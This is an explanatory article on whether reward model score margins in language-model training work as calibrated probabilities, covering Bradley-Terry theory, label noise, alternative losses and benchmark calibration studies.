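# Are reward model score margins trustworthy uncertainty estimates?

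## What is a reward margin, and what would make it trustworthy?

Developers of language models use reward models to judge writing that no automatic checker can grade, such as advice, summaries or stories. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. The margin is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Many developers treat it as a measure of confidence, taking a wide margin to mean that the higher-scoring response is almost certainly better and a narrow one to mean that either response is about equally likely to be better. This practice is based on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people had compared two at a time. How well the formula holds for today's reward models has to be tested by experiment.

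### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a preference label, which records the response chosen by an annotator or a vote of annotators. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

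*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of about 40,000 response pairs built by a team at the chipmaker Nvidia. The team took prompts that real users had typed to chatbots and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The team kept the three annotations that agreed best, dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two steps, and averaged the rest. It left tied pairs in the published data but did not use them to train reward models. These steps remove much of the disagreement between annotators before training starts.

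To build the reward model itself, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put a small "head" in its place that outputs one number. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes for the prompt and response together (4,096 of them in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters). The Bradley-Terry model connects these scores to the labels. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the margin Δ, the score of A minus the score of B:

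p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here σ is the logistic function, so the margin is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. Each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

| Margin Δ | Probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |

Training adjusts the model to make the collected labels as probable as possible under this formula. Each pair adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the formula gives to the response the annotator chose. The penalty is 0.02 if the margin is 4 in favour of that response, and 4.02 if it is 4 in favour of the other one. This heavy penalty for confident mistakes is the main reason to hope that margins behave like probabilities, although training produces true probabilities only under certain conditions.

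The formula uses only score differences, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the result. A score of 7 therefore means little by itself, and Liu and colleagues recommend interpreting a learned reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces.

### What people do with the scores

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, gets its RLHF rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly released reward model.

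The size of the margin affects training, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write out the arithmetic for one common algorithm in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Each response gets an "advantage", the average of its margins over the other responses to the same prompt, which sets how hard training pushes the response's probability up or down. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the top one leads the others by 2, 2 and 4, so its advantage is 2.67. The margin of 4 counts twice as much as a margin of 2, even though the probability in the table only rises from 88% to 98%.

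Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so a margin of 0.01 leads to the same choice as a margin of 4.

Curators of preference data also use scores to choose training pairs. The mildest rule uses only the sign of the margin. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a filter that drops every pair whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead select pairs with wide margins. They argue that noise seldom flips the preference in these pairs, which makes them the safest to learn from. They combined margins from several sources into one probability and kept the top tenth of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Policies trained on that tenth beat policies trained on the whole dataset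 by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality.

Several other methods instead select pairs with small margins, on the intuition that models learn most from ambiguous comparisons, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that preferring large margins and preferring small ones can lead to opposite decisions about the same pair when one rule takes its margin from a reward model and the other from scores implied by the policy's probabilities.

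Margins can also be used to decide which labels people should check. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a language model label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and ranks the pairs by how strongly the margin supports the label. It keeps the labels at the top of the ranking. It asks people about pairs lower down, where the margin is small or contradicts the label. It flips the labels at the very bottom, where the margin strongly contradicts them, without asking anyone. On two standard datasets, this matched full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human work.

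A method treats the margin as a measure of confidence when it flips a label because the margin is wide, discards a pair because the margin is small, or pushes a policy twice as hard because the margin is twice as wide. Best-of-N and the sign filter need only a correct ranking.

### Calibration and discrimination

To see what "confidence" could mean here, suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs for which we know the preferred response. In 50 pairs the margin is 0.5, and the model scores the preferred response higher in 31 of them. In the other 50 the margin is 4, and the model does so in 40 of them.

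Predictions with larger margins are correct more often, 80% of the time against 62% for those with smaller margins. The margin therefore has some discrimination, meaning that it tends to rank correct predictions above wrong ones, whatever its scale. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

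A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the pairs given a probability of 80% turn out right. In the example, the formula gives 62% at a margin of 0.5, which matches the true share of 31 out of 50. At a margin of 4 it gives 98%, but the true share is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 18 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of such gaps. To compute it, the analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that was right, and weights each bin by its number of predictions. Half the pairs in the example have almost no gap and half have a gap of 18 points, so the ECE is about 9%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, counts every pair in both orders when computing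 ECE, because 98% for A over B is the same prediction as 2% for B over A. This doesn't change the ECE in the example.

The average doesn't show that all the error in this example is in the pairs with wide margins, which are the pairs a filter like Deng and colleagues' would keep.

Calibration and discrimination can also come apart completely. A model that gave every pair in the example a probability of 71%, the overall share of correct predictions, would have an ECE of zero and would be useless for deciding which pairs to check. Multiplying all the original scores by ten would leave the ranking exactly as it was and raise the ECE to about 29%. Recalibration exploits this independence: it fits a map from raw scores to probabilities after training, on held-out labelled data, and could repair the example by assigning 80% to a margin of 4. (Conformal prediction uses held-out labels differently,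 to build intervals or sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate.)

### Two ways to be unsure

A margin near zero gives a probability near 50%, and there are two quite different ways to arrive there.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a preference pair in which someone asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response mentions mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments, and the other suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator chose the condiments, but another person might well choose the Cajun mix, and more data would not show either of them to be wrong. This uncertainty, which lies in the labels themselves, is called aleatoric. One person's choices can also vary over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same response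 in only 17 of the 29 pairs where they had first found one slightly better, and in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first found one much better. The sample is small, but when people reverse their own choices this often, their labels cannot support a probability close to 100%.

The second pair, which Liu and colleagues use as their running example, comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Somebody asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check recent sources. This question has a right answer, but a reward model that learned nothing about South African politics in training might score the two responses about equally. This kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it.

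Suppose both pairs receive a margin of 0.1, which the formula converts to 52%. That may accurately predict how a crowd would split over the beef patties, but for the president it reflects the model's ignorance. The first pair needs no further work and the second needs somebody to look up a fact, but nobody could tell them apart from the margin alone. The dispute about small margins in data selection seems to come from the same ambiguity. It makes sense to drop such pairs if they are mostly noise, and to seek them out if they mostly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

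*RewardUQ* sets out the standard decomposition, in which the total variance of a yes-or-no label is the variance of p across plausible models (the epistemic part) plus the average of p(1 − p) (the aleatoric part). One can estimate the epistemic part by measuring disagreement within an ensemble of several reward models, or of several heads on one model. If two models both give a pair a margin of 0, p is 0.5 for each, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one gives +4 and the other −4, the average p is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but the epistemic part is now 0.23. A single reward model gives only one p per pair, so its margin carries no information about the epistemic part.

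Xu, Lu and colleagues build a training method on this distinction. They add a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty, based on how far a pair lies from the training data. When this uncertainty is high, they send the pair to an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades responses by writing out a verdict. They don't send pairs that only have a small margin, reasoning that a judge can do little about real differences in taste. In some other training runs, LLM judges do all the scoring. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, uses one to compare all pairs of responses to each prompt.

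A reward model can also produce a wide margin on a pair it hasn't learned to score correctly. Huang and colleagues found a pair in a published dataset for which the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one. If that margin were log-odds, it would mean 99.8% confidence in the wrong answer. Deng and colleagues observed that pairs picked for their wide margin under one reward model can look ambiguous under another that does about equally well on benchmarks.

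### Three tests

This suggests checking, for any reward model, whether accuracy rises with the margin, whether the probabilities match the observed frequencies, and whether both properties hold when the data changes.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations and tests its accuracy and calibration. The model predicts a satisfaction level from 1 to 4 and is not a Bradley-Terry model, so the logistic formula does not apply directly to its margins. About half of the test pairs had a margin above 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87%, compared with 77 to 78% on all pairs. The paper then fits a logistic curve from margins to probabilities on half of the data and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. These are good results, but both halves came from the same benchmark,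 RM-Bench, so the curve may not fit other data.

A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of responses, so its reward model constantly has to score out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike what it was trained on. Accuracy can collapse when the data change. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, one Skywork reward model chose correctly on 93.1% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, which test whether superficial cues such as length and style outweigh the facts in a model's scores, its accuracy was 49.3%, slightly below chance. For its probabilities to be calibrated on those pairs, its margins would have to be close to zero.

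## When does Bradley-Terry training make the margin a probability?

Bradley-Terry training produces calibrated margins in one idealised case, and the proof takes only a few lines. Real reward models depart from that case in several ways, some of which make margins too wide and others too narrow.

### The ideal case

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and suppose that a share q of all annotators would choose A. If the reward model gives the pair a margin Δ, a randomly chosen annotator's label costs it −log σ(Δ) with probability q and −log σ(−Δ) with probability 1 − q. The average penalty is

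L(Δ) = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − q. The penalty falls while the stated probability is below the true share, rises once it is above, and reaches its only minimum where the two are equal:

σ(Δ) = q, which means Δ = log(q / (1 − q))

So the margin that minimises the average penalty is the log-odds of the label. If 80% of annotators prefer A, that margin is log 4, or about 1.39, and the average penalty is 0.50. A margin of 4 would lower the penalty on the 80% of labels that favour A, but raise it so much on the other 20% that the average would be 0.82.

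*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the training loss is the sum of a constant that no model can reduce and a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. If a single set of scores can reproduce all the true probabilities, then the model with the lowest possible loss gives exactly those probabilities on essentially every pair that the data compare. The theorem does not cover other pairs.

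In practice, Bradley-Terry training makes the margin a probability only if the model is flexible enough to represent the right scores and there are enough labels to determine them. The pairs the margin is later applied to must also resemble the training pairs, and the preferences must be ones that score differences can express.

### Preferences that no scores can express

The margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means the odds multiply. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time, so the model requires odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for A over C. The actual percentage of people who prefer A to C can differ.

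*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human preferences would follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a normal distribution instead, preferences would follow an older formula, the Thurstone model. The choice between these two distributions matters little. If 84% of people preferred A to B and 84% preferred B to C, the Thurstone model would predict that 97.7% prefer A to C, and Bradley-Terry would predict 96.6%.

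Cyclic preferences distort margins more. A group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when different attributes dominate different comparisons, according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The margins around a cycle must sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

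If the data mostly compare A with B, the best fit gets that pair right, at 67%, but gives B only a 41% chance of beating C. The model therefore ranks B and C in the wrong order purely because of which pairs were collected.

Even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits perfectly, the margin can give the probability of something other than one response being better. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. The ideal score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong source is than the weak one to produce the response. The margin gives a correct probability that A, rather than B, came from the strong source. If the strong model always used bullet points and the weak one never did, a response with bullet points would get an unlimited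 margin over one without them, regardless of content.

### One label per pair

The derivation relied on q, the share of annotators who would choose A, but preference data seldom show what q is. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote on answers from competing language models. One arena had more than 1.7 million votes from which to estimate 130 Bradley-Terry scores, one for each language model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, and a single label can only give a share of 0% or 100%.

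A reward model can therefore learn frequencies only by pooling pairs it represents similarly. Sun and colleagues prove that this works with enough labelled pairs, provided the true scores vary smoothly with the features. A neural network's probabilities and margins then approach the true ones. But their bound on the error in the margin has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it loosens as p nears 0 or 1, where margins are widest. When p is near 50%, an error of one percentage point in p shifts the margin by only 0.04. Near 98%, the same error shifts it by about 0.5.

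With too little data, the pooling can fail altogether. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, which put the fitted margin close to its true value of 1, but only one comparison of the first with the third. The first option has a 73% chance of winning that comparison. Whichever option wins, the fitted margin grows without bound in its favour, so the predicted probability that the first is preferred goes to 100% or 0%.

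Training data is called separable if the model is flexible enough to rank every pair correctly. Doubling all the scores then lowers the loss on every pair. For example, the loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. No finite set of margins minimizes the loss, so the scale of the scores depends largely on when the developer stops training.

Developers do stop training early, but usually for reasons other than calibrating the margins. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry models on about 6,800 pairs for only one pass, because further passes drastically raised the loss on held-out pairs and lowered benchmark accuracy. Stopping early limits how much the margins inflate, but it doesn't ensure that they match the log-odds when training ends. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest moving every label part of the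 way towards the model's own prediction after each pass, which reduces the influence of pairs with few comparisons.

### The cap that label noise sets

Wrong labels shrink the ideal margin. Suppose careless clicks flip 10% of labels at random. If everybody prefers A, 90% of the labels still favour A, so the ideal margin is log 9, or about 2.2, which is the largest any pair can have. If only a share q of people prefer A, the share of labels that favour A is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is closer to 50% than q is, unless q is already 50%.

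| People who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Ideal margin without flips | Ideal margin with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 90% | unlimited | 2.20 |

The cap depends on the rate of flips. It is 2.9 if 5% of labels are wrong and 1.4 if 20% are.

A margin of 2.2 on a unanimous pair is calibrated to the labels but underconfident about the preference behind them. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reward model's calibration if one tested it on carefully checked labels and the other on labels as noisy as the training data.

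In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however different the clips are. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to flipping 5% of answers. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ), whereas the standard loss uses σ(Δ) alone. With the noise term, the predicted probability can't exceed 95%, but the margin can grow past 2.9, where σ(Δ) reaches 95%, because the formula accounts for the mistakes.

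Annotators can also differ in consistency without making outright mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated annotators, multiplies the true difference in reward by a consistency factor β before applying the logistic function. At β = 0, the simulated annotator chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the better option. The ideal margin is β times the true difference, so more consistent annotators produce wider margins for the same responses. A margin of 2 may not mean the same difference in quality for reward models trained on different people's labels.

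Developers add to this effect when they combine annotations. Wang and colleagues filtered the annotations in *HelpSteer2-Preference* much as Nvidia later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the filtered data learns the log-odds of a filtered vote. Even without filtering, if 80% of individuals prefer a response, a majority vote of three will favor it 90% of the time, which raises the ideal margin from 1.39 to 2.15. Anyone who uses that margin to estimate the chance that a single user will prefer the response will be too confident.

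### Right order, wrong scale

Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant without changing the loss. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected. Wang and colleagues call Bradley-Terry models "not calibrated" for this reason. They mean that the scores have no fixed range, not that the margins fail to match observed frequencies.

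Two reward models can differ in these constants and still agree on every margin, which is a problem for ensembles that compare raw scores. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, and Sun and colleagues argue that there is no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons.

Adding a prompt-dependent constant to the scores doesn't change the margins, but training can distort the margins without changing any ranking. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks every pair of responses as the true scores do, or equivalently, if its scores are a strictly increasing function of the true scores. Suppose the true scores of three responses are 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model returns their cubes, 0, 1 and 8. It ranks all three correctly, but the true margin between the second and third is 1, which gives the third a 73%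 chance of being preferred, while the model's margin is 7, which gives it 99.9%.

Recalibration could only partly repair this model. The model gives a margin of 1 to two responses with true scores of 0 and 1, and also to two responses with true scores of 2 and 2.08, whose cubes are about 8 and 9. The correct probability is 73% for the first pair and 52% for the second, but recalibration maps each margin to a single probability, so it would assign both pairs the same one. That probability could be right on average over pairs with a margin of 1 and still be wrong for each kind of pair.

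Sun and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because choosing the best of several responses requires only ranking them correctly. They regard calibrated probabilities as unnecessary for a reward model and potentially harder to achieve. As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it was chosen or rejected, and use the classifier's output as the score.

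The argument holds for best-of-N sampling but not for all training. In Zhu and colleagues' formula for RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(λr), where r is the response's score and λ grows as the penalty weakens. Doubling all the margins has the same effect as doubling λ. Cubing the scores would distort the policy in a way that no choice of λ could undo. Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench depends only on the sign of each margin, so it can't reveal either problem.

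### Training on how much better a response is

Even a perfect log-odds margin measures how widely people agree, not how much better one response is. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone will choose the one without it, so the ideal margin is large even though the difference is trivial. Many datasets also record how strong each preference is, and several training losses use this information, which changes what the margin means.

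Wang and colleagues compared three losses. Here Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and m is how much better annotators found the chosen response (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better).

- Regular Bradley-Terry: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin Bradley-Terry, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled Bradley-Terry, their own proposal: −m log σ(Δ)

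They worked out the loss in representative cases, six of which appear below.

| Model's margin Δ | Annotated strength m | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

When annotators found one response much better and the model scores it higher by 1, the margin Bradley-Terry loss is 2.13, about seven times the regular loss, even though the ranking is correct. The larger loss pushes the two scores further apart. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, and everyone reports the same preference strength whichever response they choose. The regular loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, while the margin Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at 2.15 if the strength is 1 and at 4.10 if it is 3. The logistic formula would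 convert those last two margins to 90% and 98%, although the true share is 80%.

The scaled loss instead multiplies the whole penalty for a pair by the strength of the preference, which Wang and colleagues compare to showing the model that pair more often. If the strength doesn't depend on which response an annotator prefers, the ideal margin stays at 1.39. But suppose annotators split evenly, and those who prefer A find it much better while those who prefer B find it only slightly better. Votes for A then count three times as much, so the ideal margin is log 3, which corresponds to a 75% probability for A even though only half the annotators prefer it. The margin here gives the log-odds of a vote weighted by strength.

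Accuracy hardly registers these changes. The regular and margin versions both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled version scored 92.7.

In adaptive versions, the amount subtracted depends on the model's own margins. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, compute the average margin in each training batch and subtract it from any margin below it. They want to spread the margins out because they take scores clustered near zero as a sign of low confidence. The amount subtracted grows as the margins grow, so the margins lose any fixed relation to the share of people who prefer a response.

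In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to score replies from chatbots that play fictional characters. During training, they subtract a term M from the margin. M is larger when the reward model, used as a language model, assigns a higher probability to the chosen reply than to the rejected one. If M is held fixed, the ideal margin is the log-odds plus M, so converting the margin to a probability would require subtracting M first. When they select new training pairs, they instead add M to the margin, which would count it twice if the margin were ideal. Their method ranked replies 13% better than standard Bradley-Terry, so the distortion may well be worth it for ranking.

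### An explicit model of graded labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that the margin and scaled losses don't correspond to any account of how people choose a grade. They replace these losses with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model learns both the scores and the thresholds that divide the range of margins into grades, from "B is much better" through a tie to "A is much better".

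For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side and −0.5, −1.5 and −3 on B's side. The probability that an annotator's grade lies above a given threshold is σ(Δ − threshold), so the margin again has a probabilistic meaning, but only together with the thresholds. A margin of 2 then gives a 27% chance of "A is much better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better", 11% of a tie and 8% of any preference for B (the total is 101% because of rounding).

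Training alone doesn't fix the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training pair in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, as happens with separable data in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In their experiments, scores and thresholds kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on large thresholds. The scale therefore depends partly on the strength of that penalty, which the developer chooses.

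A standard Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs in RewardBench, by 3.83 points on average and by as much as 20. The ordinal model misranked 282, by 0.50 points on average and never by more than about 2.5. The ordinal model ranks more accurately, but the smaller size of its errors is harder to interpret, because the penalty on thresholds shrinks all margins, including those on correctly ranked pairs. Dividing the Bradley-Terry model's scores by eight would have brought its average error below 0.50 without changing any rankings.

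The team also tested whether developers could get the same benefit by fitting thresholds to an ordinary reward model after training. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal model predicted the annotated grade to within one step 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best model with thresholds fitted afterwards. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards can't recover what joint training learns, but they fitted them on the same pairs the reward models had trained on for five passes, where margins are likely to be inflated. The best of these models had scored 77.8% on its training pairs. Thresholds fitted on held-out pairs, as in ordinary recalibration, might have narrowed the gap.

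## Are larger margins more often right on standard benchmarks?

The simplest test of a margin is to sort labelled pairs by margin and count how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. Anthropic researchers published such a count in 2022, and their reward models did very well. Later studies use harder benchmarks and count differently, with more mixed results.

### The 2022 test

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The main dataset contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. To study calibration, the team held back 35% of the data, about 49,000 comparisons,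 instead of its usual 5%.

The team plotted accuracy against the margin, next to the curve the logistic formula predicts. Reward models trained only on helpfulness followed the curve closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning crowdworkers agreed with them a little more often than the formula predicted. In this test, larger margins were more often right, and the formula gave roughly the right probabilities without recalibration.

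The conditions were favourable because the test pairs came from the same crowdworkers and language models as the training pairs, and the team usually trained for a single pass, which limits how far margins inflate. The team also excluded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so the result doesn't cover near-ties, which are common when a reward model scores several responses from one policy.

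Bai and colleagues trusted the scores only on data like the training data, for people like their crowdworkers, and within the range of scores they had tested. They report that calibration got worse at high scores. When they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Some drop would be expected even from well-calibrated scores, because two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores, and narrow margins should be right less often. But the team also suspected that good replies are harder to tell apart and that its dataset contained too few of them. Either problem could make a margin of a given size less reliable among good replies.

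The largest model was also confidently wrong on a few comparisons from a separate evaluation, where its overall accuracy was 86%. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors to the better reply, which admits to not knowing. Bai and colleagues think the error may have occurred because Anthropic's researchers wrote the fluent reply themselves, whereas all the training replies came from language models.

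The results of Peng and colleagues, described in the first section, imply an accuracy of 87% on the half of the pairs with the widest margins and about 68% on the other half. Larger margins were more often right, but 13% of those in the wider half still favoured the wrong response.

### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench. In five of its six categories, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Factuality tests for accuracy, Math for correct solutions, and Safety for appropriate refusals. Precise Instruction Following tests whether a response meets a checkable demand, such as avoiding the letter "u". Focus includes one normal answer and three that miss the point of the question. Models that lead on RewardBench score at least 20 points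 lower on RewardBench 2.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry models on this benchmark's leaderboard. With four responses, they needed an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula called the Plackett–Luce model, in which the probability that response i is the best is

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3) + e^(s_4))

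where s_1 to s_4 are the four scores. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the top response gets 78%, although its margin of 2 over each runner-up would give it 88% against either one alone. (The paper's appendix prints this formula without the exponentials. That would produce negative probabilities for some reward models, so it is presumably a matter of notation.)

Each of the four responses then counts as one prediction, so the 1,763 prompts in the five categories give 7,052 predictions per model. Thies and colleagues sorted these into ten bins of equal width and compared the average predicted probability in each bin with the share of correct responses.

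Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The ranking of models by ECE agreed most closely, though imperfectly, with their ranking by overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, agreement was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers to Focus and Safety prompts vary in quality by degrees, so a model's confidence can track that quality. In Math and Precise Instruction Following, one small error can make the whole response wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide.

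Category size is another possible explanation. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the prompts behind the pooled ECE, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply only 19%, so doing well on the larger categories improves a model's pooled ECE more. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Factuality is as large as Focus but isn't among the categories with the strongest link. Computing ECE separately for each category would help settle the question.

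The overall link between calibration and accuracy may also be partly automatic. A reward model that always gave 100% to its top-scored response and 0% to the other three would have an ECE of half its error rate. The gap would equal the error rate for the top-scored responses, which are a quarter of the predictions, and a third of the error rate for the rest. A model with 84% accuracy would therefore have an ECE of 8%, and one with 73% accuracy would have 13.5%. ECE would rank such models exactly by accuracy, even though their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong. So the correlation that Thies and colleagues found is weak evidence that larger margins are more often right.

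Good calibration on the best of four doesn't guarantee good calibration on pairs either. Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, neither implies the other. In one of their examples, people rank three items in all six possible orders equally often. A model that allows only three of those orders can still correctly predict that each item comes first a third of the time. But it gives one item a two-thirds chance of beating another, when the true chance is half.

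They left out the sixth category, Ties, which tests the size of margins most directly. It contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. In Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest overall score, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on Ties. A 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained scored 76.1 overall but 88.3 on Ties. Choosing a reward model by overall accuracy can therefore mean choosing one with less sensible margins.

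### Why published ECE figures can't be compared directly

If the always-certain model's top-scoring response is right on 80% of prompts, three reasonable ways of counting give different results for that model.

| What the analyst counts | ECE |
|---|---|
| Only the favourite response to each prompt | 20% |
| All four responses, pooled | 10% |
| The right response against each wrong one, as separate pairs | 7 to 20% |

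The last row is a range because accuracy on pairs depends on how many wrong responses the model scores above the right one. If the favourite is right, it wins all three of its pairs. If the favourite is wrong, the right response loses at least one pair but may win the other two, so accuracy on pairs lies between 80% and 93%. With more than four options, pooled ECE shrinks further. Thies and colleagues found values near zero for models that rank many items, almost regardless of how well calibrated the models were, because each ranking gets a tiny probability and the gaps that ECE averages are therefore tiny too.

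Preference datasets store the chosen and rejected responses in fixed places, so an analyst might mistake the probability of the chosen response for the model's confidence. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that accuracy is then perfect whenever this probability is above 50%, because the chosen response is correct by definition. The analyst can avoid this error by using the probability of whichever response the model scores higher, or by counting each pair in both orders. In the first section's example of 100 pairs, treating "chosen" as the correct answer in every bin would raise the ECE from about 9% to 34%.

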